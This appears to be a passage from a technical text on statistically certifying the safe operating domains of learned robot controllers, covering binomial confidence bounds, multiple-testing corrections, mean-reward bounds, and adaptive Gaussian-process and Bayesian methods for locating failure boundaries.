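This is the formula behind the earlier table, where 20 episodes without a failure gave 10.9% at 90% confidence. For the same result, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, or a failure rate of up to 16.8%. Both numbers are correct, but the survey uses a two-sided 95% interval, which allows at most a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas a pass rule needs only an upper bound on the failure rate. A reader comparing two maps therefore has to check which convention each uses.

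The 90% confidence level means that if many evaluators repeated the whole test on the same controller, at most 10% of them would compute a bound below its true failure probability.

### Why the usual approximation fails near zero

Textbooks often teach a simpler bound, the Wald bound, which treats the observed failure rate $\hat p = k/N$ as if it followed a normal distribution:

$$\hat p + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

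The one-sided Wald bound at 90% confidence uses $z = 1.28$. With no failures, $\hat p$ is zero, so the bound is zero even after a single episode. The bound can also be too low after one failure. It falls below 5% with one failure in 46 episodes, but a controller that fails 5% of the time has a 32% chance of failing at most once in 46 episodes. The evaluator would therefore have a 32% risk of wrongly passing that controller, while believing the risk was 10%.

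Running more episodes doesn't reliably make the Wald interval for the failure rate more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the two-sided 95% interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, it does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from experiments with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of the total. Their upper limit falls from 0.5006% with 591 trials to 0.4997% with 592, so their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

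Robotics papers still use this approximation. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark with 10 episodes per task, gives a margin of about 19 percentage points for a success rate near 90%, so the interval would extend to 109%. For one failure in 10 episodes, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate is 34%.

Statisticians disagree about the best replacement. Brown and colleagues recommend three other intervals, including Wilson's, but not Clopper-Pearson. They want the actual confidence to be close to the stated level on average, whereas Clopper-Pearson never lets it fall below that level and often exceeds it. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) chooses Clopper-Pearson over Wilson, despite the wider intervals, because its safety argument needs that guarantee. The same reasoning applies to a domain map. Using a one-sided Wilson bound at 90% confidence, a controller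 would pass a 5% failure threshold after 32 episodes without failure, but a controller that fails 5% of the time has a 19% chance of completing 32 episodes without failure.

The evaluator can avoid most of this caution by choosing $N$ well. With 76 episodes, a point passes the 5% threshold only if no episode fails, and a controller with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes 2% of the time. With 77 episodes, one failure is allowed and that chance rises to 9.7%, close to the permitted 10%. The extra episode also makes a good controller much more likely to pass.

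### What breaks independence

The binomial formula assumes that every episode at a point has the same failure probability and that no episode affects another. To meet these conditions in simulation, GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode and fully reset the simulator in between.

Treating repeated runs from the same starting state as independent is a common mistake. Suppose an evaluator runs five episodes from each of nine starting states, the starting state almost entirely determines the outcome, and none of the episodes fails. The formula gives an upper bound of 5.0% on the failure rate for 45 episodes, but the evidence is closer to that from nine episodes, for which the bound is 23%.

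*Physical AI* says that trials on real machines may be correlated because they share a setup or operator, or because the machine runs continuously. If a battery drains over a series of flights, the later flights are more like one another and more dangerous than the first. A policy with memory can also carry information from one episode to the next unless the evaluator clears its memory. If the vendor runs the controller as a remote service, the evaluator needs assurance that nobody will update the controller during the tests.

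Dependence between grid points is less of a problem. An evaluator may use the same random seeds at every point, as long as the correction for testing many points allows for this dependence.

### How many episodes a point needs

With no failures, the point passes if $1-\delta^{1/N} \le p^*$, which means

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p^*)}$$

At 90% confidence, a threshold of 5% requires 45 episodes and a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,302. For the delivery drone, which is allowed one failure in 10,000 six-minute flights, the minimum is 23,025 episodes, or about 2,300 hours of flight for a single condition. Raising the confidence level adds fewer episodes than tightening the threshold. At the 5% threshold, going from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles the episodes from 45 to 90.

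Each failure raises the number of episodes needed to pass. GS and colleagues calculated that a 5% threshold requires at least 77 episodes if one fails, 306 if 10 fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. Nobody knows the number of failures in advance, so when planning the test it is more useful to know how likely a controller is to pass. The next table gives this chance for different true failure rates, at a 5% threshold and 90% confidence.

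| Episodes | Failures allowed | True rate 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 64% | 40% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 77 | 1 | 82% | 54% | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 306 | 10 | over 99.9% | 95% | 69% | 32% | 10% |
| 2,275 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 85% | 10% |

All four tests are equally strict for a controller at the threshold, but the shorter ones reject many good controllers. A 45-episode test is more likely to reject than pass a controller that fails only 2% of the time. About 300 episodes per point is reasonable if the evaluator expects failure rates of up to 2%. No realistic number of episodes will clearly show whether a controller that fails 4.9% of the time meets the threshold.

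Tests of robot arms usually fall short of this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations often use only 10 to 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one team that ran 50 trials per condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. Fifty trials are enough to establish a failure rate below 5% only if none fails, whereas 200 trials are enough with up to five failures.

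The evaluator has to fix $N$ before looking at the results. The bound from GS and colleagues does not cover their suggestion to save effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. Suppose the evaluator checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes, which are the minimums for zero, one, two and three failures, and stops at the first pass. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time then has about a 20% chance of passing, twice the stated risk. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of planned checks restores the guarantee. The evaluator can always stop early once there are too many failures to pass. If the plan allows at most 10 failures in 306 episodes, for example, the evaluator can stop at the eleventh failure because the remaining episodes could not change the verdict.

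### Correcting for many points

With a 10% risk of a false pass at each point, the chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of points tested. If nine conditions are all slightly worse than the threshold and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 61%, assuming the tests are independent. Statisticians call this probability the *familywise error rate*.

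The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate below $\delta$ by testing each of $m$ points at $\delta/m$. For nine points and 90% overall confidence, each point needs 98.9% confidence, which raises the minimum number of episodes from 45 to 88. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the tests depend on each other (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*), so the points can share random seeds.

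GS and colleagues rejected the TRPO-Lagrangian car policy in the nominal condition because of this correction. Its 460 failures would have given a passing bound of 4.9% if they had tested only one point, but correcting for nine points raised the bound to 5.1%. The policy passed with perfect sensors and actuator noise of 0.05 and 0.10, where it failed 444 and 435 times, so the demonstrated domain includes these two noisy conditions but not the undisturbed one.

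Actuator noise probably doesn't improve the policy. At this failure rate, the number of failures typically varies by about 20 between identical runs, and two further runs of the nominal condition gave 459 and 481. An isolated hole in a map near the threshold usually results from running too few episodes.

Hemerik describes two refinements. Šidák's correction is slightly less strict but assumes that the tests are independent, and for nine points it reduces the number of episodes needed only from 88 to 87. Holm's method ranks the points from the strongest evidence to the weakest. It tests the first at $\delta/9$, the second at $\delta/8$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. It passes every point that Bonferroni passes and sometimes more, without any extra assumption, so there is little reason not to use it. Holm's method would not have changed the verdict on the car's nominal condition.

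The correction also has to cover all the claims that will be relied on together. GS and colleagues corrected separately for each policy and each type of noise, so each of their maps has 90% confidence on its own. A buyer who relies on the Gaussian, uniform and adversarial maps of one policy is guaranteed only 70% confidence that all three are right.

Large grids need many episodes mainly because they have many points. Five axes with five levels each make 3,125 points. With Bonferroni, each point needs 202 episodes without failure, so the grid needs 631,250. This grid has 347 times as many points as a nine-point grid but needs only 2.3 times as many episodes per point. Without the correction, it would still need 140,625 episodes. The correction matters more for a controller whose failure rate is close to the threshold. A controller with an observed failure rate of 4% would need about 870 episodes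 to pass at a single point without the correction, but about 7,200 per point with the correction for 3,125 points.

An evaluator can reduce the correction by exploring with one set of episodes and confirming with another. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) makes its final decision about communication policies this way, with Clopper-Pearson bounds on fresh scenarios and a correction for the number of policies it confirms. An evaluator who uses a rough sweep of 3,125 points to pick 50 for confirmation has to correct for only those 50, each of which needs 122 new episodes without failure.

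### Claiming a whole region or nothing

The correction is needed when an evaluator wants to keep whichever points pass. It is unnecessary if the evaluator names a set of points in advance and makes a claim only if all of them pass.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed this rule for products that have to meet several standards. The paper's example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colour-fastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at the full risk $\delta$ and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians now call this an *intersection-union test*.

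If the claim that every grid point meets the failure-rate limit is false, at least one point exceeds the limit. The grid can then be wrongly accepted only if that point passes its own test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Requiring the other points to pass as well cannot raise this probability. Each point can therefore be tested at level $\delta$ instead of $\delta/9$, which lowers the minimum for nine grid points from 88 episodes each to 45, or from 792 to 405 in total.

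The disadvantage is that a single failed point defeats the whole claim. The evaluator can't then claim only the eight points that passed, because the correction guards against choosing points after the test. Suppose a controller fails 2% of the time at every point and the evaluator runs 306 episodes at each. The controller has a 95% chance of passing any one point but only about a 65% chance of passing all nine. Over thousands of points, it would almost certainly fail at least one. The rule therefore suits a small set of conditions that the customer requires anyway.

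The test can also be stricter than necessary. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests that should both fail. Each passes by luck with probability $\delta$, so both pass with probability $\delta^2$. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers may relax the individual tests to compensate. An evaluator of a controller should not do this. Berger showed that the risk of wrongly passing the whole grid reaches the full $\delta$ when one condition is just over the threshold and the others are very safe, as in a map with one bad corner.

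The same rule applies when one condition must meet several requirements. If the evaluator sets a second, lower threshold for exceeding the safety budget, as suggested earlier, the condition must pass both tests, and neither test needs a correction.

### Testing outward in a fixed order

Another method keeps more of the domain when a point fails. The evaluator writes down the order of the points in advance, usually from the nominal condition outward, and tests each one at the full risk $\delta$. Testing stops at the first failure, and all the points before it belong to the demonstrated domain.

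This *fixed-sequence test* needs no correction, for a similar reason. The evaluator can make a false claim only if the first truly unsafe condition in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to choose settings for prediction models, such as the cut-off above which an image classifier reports an object. It controls any error rate the user specifies, without assuming that the rate rises or falls steadily with the setting. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) expresses the method as a series of upper confidence bounds compared with a threshold, the same form as the pass rule for a grid point.

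On the car's Gaussian grid, a natural testing order starts with no noise, raises actuator noise to 0.05 and 0.10, and then adds sensor noise. Without a correction, the first three bounds are 4.9%, 4.7% and 4.6%, so all three points pass and the safe region no longer has a hole at the nominal condition. The next point, with sensor noise of 0.05, fails in 74% of episodes, so testing stops and the other five points would not have needed any episodes. GS and colleagues did not fix an order beforehand, so this only illustrates the method and is not a valid result for their policy.

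The three methods compare as follows for nine points at 90% overall confidence.

| Method | Episodes per point if none fail | Loss when one point fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 88 | That point |
| Whole region or nothing | 45 | The entire claim |
| Fixed order | 45 | That point and every later one |

Fixed order works best when conditions get steadily worse along the sequence. A safe condition that fails by chance near the start ends the test early, so it is worth running more than the minimum number of episodes at each point. The chosen order can also be wrong if, as with Glossop and colleagues' drone, lower mass causes larger errors than added payload.

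A grid with several axes has no single order for testing its points outward. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer two extensions. One starts several sequences and divides $\delta$ equally among them. The other arranges the points in a graph and gives each an initial share of $\delta$, which may be zero. When a point passes, its share moves to its neighbours in proportions the evaluator fixed beforehand.

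Suppose the evaluator has five disturbances and wants to test each alone at four levels above nominal. The evaluator tests the nominal condition first with the full $\delta = 0.1$, which takes 45 episodes. If it passes, each of the five sequences gets 0.02 and needs 77 episodes per point. The total is 1,585 episodes if nothing fails. The graph does not include combined disturbances, so the evaluator still has to add the combinations that matter.

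### Bounds on mean reward

Some requirements concern an average, such as mean delivery time or mean energy use. In reinforcement learning, the usual average is the mean reward per episode. Clopper-Pearson does not apply to these averages, because each episode produces a number instead of a pass or a failure.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for any quantity that always lies between two known limits $a$ and $b$. If the observed mean over $N$ independent episodes is $\bar R$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true mean $\mu$ satisfies

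$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar R - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The margin between the mean reward and its lower bound depends on the range of possible rewards, even if nearly all episodes score about the same. GS and colleagues report this lower bound for every condition. In the nominal condition of the point-robot task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean reward of 21.72 over 10,000 episodes, and the lower bound was −278.27. The margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of 20,000 and a correction for nine points.

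With sensor and actuator noise of 0.10, the same policy's mean reward fell to 0.95 and its bound to −299.04. Neither bound rules out a negative mean reward, so neither gives the customer useful assurance. Showing even that the nominal mean is above zero would take about 1.9 million episodes, because the margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The same margin of 300 is acceptable for the ant, whose nominal mean reward is about 2,881. A Hoeffding bound is useful only when the margin is small compared with the difference the evaluator cares about.

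A bound that uses the observed spread of the rewards can do better. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved one for quantities between 0 and 1. Rescaled to the range from $a$ to $b$, with $V$ for the sample variance, it becomes

$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar R - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} - \frac{7\,(b-a)\ln(2/\delta)}{3\,(N-1)}$$

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the point robot, this term alone is about 24, so the bound would be about −2.5 even if every episode had scored exactly 21.72. That is far better than −278 but still below zero.

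The problem is the range of 20,000. The evaluator can't replace it with the range observed in the tests, because the bound has to allow for a rare, terrible episode that did not occur. They may be able to derive tighter limits from the reward formula and the episode length. Otherwise, they can turn the requirement into a yes-or-no question before testing, such as whether an episode's reward is at least 15, and use Clopper-Pearson. This bounds how often the controller performs poorly, which is usually more relevant to safety than a mean.

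Clopper-Pearson is also the best of these bounds for failure counts. If no episode fails, Clopper-Pearson requires 45 episodes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, while the empirical Bernstein bound requires 141 and Hoeffding requires 461.

### Safe at the points, on average or everywhere

A grid test supports the claim that the controller is safe only at the tested points. GS and colleagues draw their domains as continuous green areas, but their statistics cover just the points where they ran episodes.

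To test whether the controller is safe *on average* over a region, the evaluator draws a new condition at random from the region for each episode, then applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to all the episodes together. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) likewise defines a policy's performance as the mean over a distribution of environments. The number of episodes needed does not depend on the number of axes. With five axes, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to bound the average failure rate at 5%, whereas the grid needed 631,250. But the result depends on the distribution of conditions the evaluator chose, and a controller that always fails in a twentieth of the region can still pass.

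In the car tests, TRPO-Lagrangian passed when GS and colleagues drew new physical parameters for every episode at a randomization level of 0.25, with a failure rate of 4.3% and a bound of 4.8%. It did not pass at any of the nine fixed combinations of mass and friction, although eight of them had observed failure rates below 5%. The highest rate was 5.25%, with mass and friction both at 0.75 times normal. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

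A stricter limit on the average failure rate also limits how much of the region can be unsafe. If the average is at most 0.25%, then at most 0.25/5, or 5%, of conditions can have a failure rate above 5%, because a larger share would push the average above 0.25%. Showing this takes 920 episodes without a failure, regardless of the number of axes. The test does not show where any unsafe conditions lie.

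The strongest claim is that the controller is safe *everywhere in a region*. No finite number of tests can establish this alone, because a narrow pocket of failures could lie between any two tested conditions. The evaluator also needs either a justified limit on how quickly the failure probability can change between conditions or a mathematical proof about the controller. Without one of these, even the position of the boundary is uncertain. For example, with no actuator noise, the point-robot policy failed in 2.9% of episodes with perfect sensors and in 39% with sensor noise of 0.05. If the failure rate changes continuously, it must cross 5% somewhere between those two noise levels, but the grid has no points there.

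## Finding the boundary with fewer runs

Most episodes in a grid run under conditions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. For the point-robot policy, the sensor-noise levels worth testing lie between 0 and 0.05. An evaluator who chooses each test after seeing the earlier results can concentrate episodes in that range.

### Bisection along one axis

Suppose an evaluator wants to find, to within 0.00625, how much sensor noise a controller tolerates on a range from 0 to 0.10. A grid with that spacing has 17 points, but bisection needs only six tests. The evaluator tests both ends first. If the controller passes at 0 and fails at 0.10, the next test is at 0.05. If the controller passes there, the boundary is in the upper half of the range; otherwise it is in the lower half. Each midpoint test halves the interval containing the boundary, so four of them narrow it to 0.00625.

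Testing fewer points also weakens the Bonferroni correction, so each point needs fewer episodes. At 90% overall confidence and a 5% threshold, six points need 80 episodes each without failure, or 480 in total, while 17 points need 101 each, or 1,717 in total.

Bisection works only if more noise or a larger change in dynamics never helps the controller. Suppose the controller fails with a hanging parcel of 1 kg, because the parcel swings in time with its corrections, but passes with one of 2 kg. Since the controller passes at both 0 and 2 kg, the evaluator never tests the weights in between and misses the failure. If performance gets worse in both directions from nominal, as with the drone that flew worse when lighter, the evaluator has to bisect each side separately.

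The boundary is harder to find when disturbances are combined. With five disturbances, there are 31 ways to raise one or more of them at equal rates. Bisecting along all 31 directions takes 156 points and still leaves the boundary between those directions unknown.

### Level-set estimation with a Gaussian process

A surrogate model can fill in the conditions between tests. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted failure rate $\mu(c)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ for every condition, tested or not. It relies on the assumption that similar conditions have similar failure rates, with similarity given by a kernel such as

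$$\phi(c,c') = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(c_j-c'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big)$$

The length scale $\ell_j$ is roughly how far one must move along axis $j$ before the failure rate can change much. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the failure rates measured so far, relative to a prior guess. Let $\boldsymbol\phi(c)$ be the similarities between $c$ and the tested conditions, $\Phi$ the similarities among the tested conditions, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the measurement error. Then

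$$\mu(c) = \boldsymbol\phi(c)^\top(\Phi+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(c) = \phi(c,c) - \boldsymbol\phi(c)^\top(\Phi+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\boldsymbol\phi(c)$$

again with the prediction measured relative to the prior guess. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured rates, and nearby tests get most of the weight. The measurement error can be large. For a true failure rate of 5%, the rate observed in 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

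Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, use these two numbers to sort conditions by whether a function lies above or below a threshold. For a domain map, the function is the failure probability and the threshold is $p^*$. Each condition gets an interval from $L(c)$ to $U(c)$, a fixed number of standard deviations either side of $\mu(c)$. If the whole interval is below $p^*$, the condition counts as safe, and if it is all above, as unsafe. Otherwise the condition stays undecided. The next test goes to the undecided condition with the greatest *ambiguity*,

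$$a(c) = \min\{\,U(c)-p^*,\; p^*-L(c)\,\}$$

Here is how four conditions might compare at a 5% threshold, with intervals of 1.96 standard deviations on each side.

| Predicted failure rate | Standard deviation | Interval | Label | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.0 to 4.0% | Safe | none |
| 5.5% | 1% | 3.5 to 7.5% | Undecided | 1.5 |
| 15% | 8% | −0.7 to 30.7% | Undecided | 5.7 |
| 20% | 3% | 14.1 to 25.9% | Unsafe | none |

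The next run goes to the condition with a predicted rate of 15%, although another is much closer to the threshold, because so little is known about it. Once its uncertainty has shrunk, the tests move towards the boundary. (The negative lower limit is a side effect of fitting a Gaussian process directly to probabilities.)

Gotovos and colleagues tried the method on recorded data, including chlorophyll levels in Lake Zurich and the response times of internet servers. It needed clearly fewer measurements than a rule that always tests the most uncertain point. They also extended it to choose tests in batches of 30, which suits a simulator that runs many episodes in parallel. Taking the 30 most ambiguous conditions produces a cluster of near-identical tests. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the conditions one at a time and update the uncertainty after each choice. The update doesn't have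 to wait for the run, because the formula for $\sigma^2(c)$ does not contain the results $\mathbf{y}$.

Gotovos and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, the method labels every condition correctly to within a small tolerance around the threshold. The proof assumes that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process used to model it. It also needs wide intervals, which for 3,125 conditions and 90% confidence extend 6.3 standard deviations either side of the mean by the hundredth test. In their experiments, they used 3 standard deviations.

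### Ranges with no known outer limit

Level-set estimation needs a list of candidate conditions, and an evaluator with a sealed controller may not know how far out the list should go. Chen and Fuge (2017), in *Active Expansion Sampling for Learning Feasible Domains in an Unbounded Input Space*, start from one condition and work outwards. They fit a Gaussian process to a hidden score $f(c)$ that is positive where the system is acceptable and negative where it is not. With $\bar f(c)$ and $V(c)$ for the score's predicted mean and variance, $\Phi_N$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\epsilon$ for a chosen margin, they measure the need for a test by

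$$p_\epsilon(c) = \Phi_N\!\left(-\frac{|\bar f(c)|+\epsilon}{\sqrt{V(c)}}\right)$$

This is the probability that the predicted label is wrong by more than the margin. At a predicted boundary, where $\bar f = 0$, the probability for a margin of 0.5 is 31% if the variance is 1, but almost zero if nearby tests have reduced the variance to 0.01. The method therefore doesn't keep retesting parts of the boundary it has already located.

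At each step, the method draws candidate conditions around the latest test. If the candidates with a high $p_\epsilon$ include both predicted safe and predicted unsafe conditions, it keeps tracing the boundary. Otherwise it searches further out for separate safe regions. The choice of test also depends on distance from a centre near the start, because $p_\epsilon$ alone would send tests infinitely far away. Chen and Fuge prove a bound on the labelling error within the explored region, again assuming that the Gaussian process is right. An evaluator can usually stop once the boundary around the nominal condition is complete, since a separate safe region far beyond it is rarely useful.

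### Bayesian safety validation

The methods above draw a boundary but do not estimate how often the system will fail in service. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, do both. They need an operational model $\omega(c)$, which gives the relative frequency of each condition in use. They fit a Gaussian process to a transformed version of the outcomes, which keeps the predicted failure probability $\hat p(c)$ between 0 and 1. In each round $t$, the algorithm adds three tests, chosen by different rules:

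- **Explore uncertainty.** Test the condition with the highest $\sigma(c)\,\omega(c)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. As $t$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and rare conditions get their turn.
- **Refine the boundary.** Test the condition with the highest $\big[\hat p(c)(1-\hat p(c)) + \lambda\sigma(c)\big]\,\omega(c)^{1/(\alpha t)}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The product $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ peaks at $\hat p = 0.5$.
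- **Sample likely failures.** Draw a condition at random from those where $\hat p(c)+\lambda\sigma(c)$ is at least 0.5, giving more weight to common conditions and probable failures.

These rules deliberately produce far more failures than normal operation would. To recover the true rate, Moss and colleagues use importance sampling, which weights each test by how common its condition is in service relative to how often the tests visit it. If $q(c)$ is the distribution of tests and $F_i$ is 1 when test $i$ fails, then

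$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}[F] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{\omega(c)}{q(c)}\,F\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\omega(c_i)}{q(c_i)}\,F_i$$

Suppose 1% of a drone's flights are in strong wind, where it fails half the time, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.5%, so 1,000 ordinary flights produce about five failures. If the evaluator makes half of the 1,000 test flights windy, about 250 fail. Each failure is weighted by the real share of windy flights divided by their share in the test, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is still 250 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.5%. The typical error falls from about 45% of the true rate to about 5%. The estimate's accuracy depends on the 1% figure for strong wind, and the estimate will be too low if the tests neglect a condition that causes failures.

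For deterministic systems, Moss and colleagues apply the weights to the surrogate's predictions on a 500 by 500 grid of conditions, so any error in those predictions directly affects the estimate. For systems with random outcomes, they take a weighted average of the observed results. Their 99% interval relies on a normal approximation, like the Wald bound, and is not guaranteed to have 99% coverage.

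The first comparison used three artificial problems with known answers. One has a single failure region in a very unlikely part of the range, another has two separate squares, and the third has several rounded regions. The same surrogate was given 999 tests chosen either by the paper's own rules or by one of four non-adaptive schemes, such as an even grid or uniform random sampling. The table shows the error in the estimated failure probability, as a percentage of the true value.

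| Problem | Three rules | Best non-adaptive scheme | Worst non-adaptive scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single region | 0.7% | 26% | 58% |
| Two squares | 0.7% | 17% | 27% |
| Rounded regions | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |

An even grid did almost as well as the three rules on the last problem. Plain random sampling from the operational model found no failures on the first problem within its budget of about 250,000 tests.

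Moss and colleagues also removed the rules in turn, using the two squares and only 90 tests. Boundary refinement alone had an error of 94%, because it kept tracing one failure region and missed the other. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, close to the 3.6% of all three rules together, so it accounted for most of the accuracy. Adding the other two rules raised the share of tests that found a failure from 4% to 30%.

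The real-world case tested a neural network that looks for a runway in simulated camera images. The tests varied the angle of approach from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Of 999 tests, 571 failed, whereas ordinary sampling would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% and settled after just over 400 tests. Nobody knows the true probability, so the estimate's accuracy remains unchecked. The company Xwing was using the method to supplement its evidence for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US aviation authority.

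The boundary rule needs to be changed for mapping a controller's safe domain, because it concentrates tests on conditions with an estimated failure probability near 50%. That is the natural dividing line if every condition either always fails or never does, but with a noisy controller and a 5% threshold, most of those tests would fall well outside the safe domain. Replacing $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ with a term that peaks at the threshold, $\hat p = p^*$, or using the ambiguity above, avoids this.

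### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing has a narrower aim. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes it as using reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It chooses disturbances step by step within an episode, whereas the methods above choose a condition and let the episode run. Unlike the adversaries described earlier, it looks for disturbances that are probable as well as harmful.

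At $r = 1.2$, the toy machine recovers from starts within 5 of the target. Suppose it starts at 4 and receives independent random pushes with standard deviation 0.5. One outward push of 1.2 at the first step is just enough to put it beyond recovery. A series of outward pushes that starts at 0.37 and shrinks by a sixth each step has the same effect and is about seven times as likely. This series is the likeliest failure, so it is what adaptive stress testing should return. Engineers could learn from it that the machine is vulnerable to a run of modest pushes, but not that about 9% of episodes from this start fail, or how that rate changes with $r$. The method is therefore useful for finding failures inside a domain that looks safe, but not for mapping the domain.

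### Applications to robot policies

Liao, Cui and colleagues reported a surrogate-guided test on a real robot arm in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (July 2026). They fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0 on three tasks, such as setting a cup upright. They then varied the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint, and ran each of the 2,331 feasible combinations once, at about a minute per run. With a complete record of the results, they could replay different testing strategies.

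Each strategy was limited to 100 trials per task, and the guided ones began with 30 random trials. Guided testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The saving is smaller than on Moss and colleagues' first two problems, perhaps because Liao and colleagues wanted to predict the score everywhere and low scores were not rare. Liao and colleagues graded partial progress, for example from 0 to 6, and assumed that repeated trials would give nearly the same result. A single trial per condition cannot show whether the failure rate there is below 5%, so their surrogate helps identify where more trials are needed.

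Kim used a simpler two-stage plan in simulation. The first stage spread 20,000 runs evenly over eight parameters, including friction and mass, with 10,000 runs for each of two robot arms. The second stage ran one of the arms another 10,000 times in conditions where 30 to 70% of first-stage runs had succeeded. This produced a formula for the friction at which half of attempts fail, which is about 0.56 for a 0.5 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. However, the controller was a hand-written script, not a learned policy, and the second-stage conditions caused far too many failures to help locate the boundary where 5% of attempts fail.

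### What a surrogate can miss

The main objection to these surrogates is that their safe regions depend on an assumption about smoothness. Gotovos and colleagues acknowledge that, without assumptions about the function, finding its level set from few samples is "a hopeless endeavor". *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models (2026)* limits Gaussian processes here to functions that are at least continuous. A controller that switches to another mode at a certain speed could violate this condition. Averaging over many starting states often helps, because different starts begin to fail at different points, but it cannot smooth out a switch that affects every start at the same point.

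A continuous function can still have a small pocket of failures. Suppose the evaluator has measured two safe conditions exactly, half a length scale either side of an untested one. The formula for $\sigma^2(c)$ then reduces the standard deviation at the untested condition to 17% of its original value. If the true length scale is one fifth of the assumed value, the standard deviation should have stayed at nearly 100%. The formula does not use the measured results, so they cannot correct this error while the length scale stays fixed. Evaluators usually estimate the length scale from the same tests, and if all of those miss the pocket, the estimate will tend to be long.

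Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the test expected to add most to the region identified as meeting the threshold. They prove that their method keeps exploring even if the Gaussian process is wrong, but the guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no assurance for a fixed number of tests, such as 500.

More random tests help only if the pocket is large enough. A pocket that spans a fifth of the range on each of five axes occupies 0.03% of the volume, so it takes about 7,200 random tests to have a 90% chance of hitting it at least once.

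### Confirming the proposed region with fresh runs

The evaluator can make the final claim without relying on the surrogate. After using the surrogate to choose a region, they fix that region, draw new conditions from it at random, and run a new episode for each. They apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to these episodes alone. The bound makes no assumption about smoothness, so a bad surrogate can lead to wasted runs or a region that fails, but it cannot raise the risk of a false pass above $\delta$. Reusing the exploratory episodes would remove this guarantee, as reusing episodes from a pilot run would.

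Testing the region's outer edge separately from its interior is sensible because the surrogate is most likely to be wrong near the boundary. If the evaluator claims the region only when both parts pass, neither test needs a correction for multiple testing. But if the evaluator tests only one region and it fails, there is nothing to report. A better plan is to use the surrogate to choose several nested regions, such as those with predicted failure rates below 1%, 2% and 3%. The evaluator tests them from smallest to largest with fresh runs and stops at the first failure. Because this is a fixed-sequence test, the test of each region can use the full risk $\delta$.

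Fresh runs on randomly drawn conditions bound only the average failure rate in each region, so the controller can still fail in a small part of a region. They therefore resolve the objection only for claims about the average.

### Stopping a test early

Stopping as soon as the bound falls below the threshold saves expensive hardware runs, but each extra look at a fixed-sample bound gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass during a lucky streak, as in the earlier example with four checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees (2026)* simulated a comparison between two groups of pupils with no real difference, using a test with a 5% error rate. The chance of a false finding was 19.5% by the tenth look and 37.6% by the hundredth. According to *Always Valid Inference (2015)*, it can reach 100% with unlimited data.

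The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold together with the stated confidence. If $U_N$ is the upper bound after $N$ episodes and $p$ the true failure probability, then

$$\Pr(p \le U_N \text{ for every } N \ge 1) \ge 1-\delta$$

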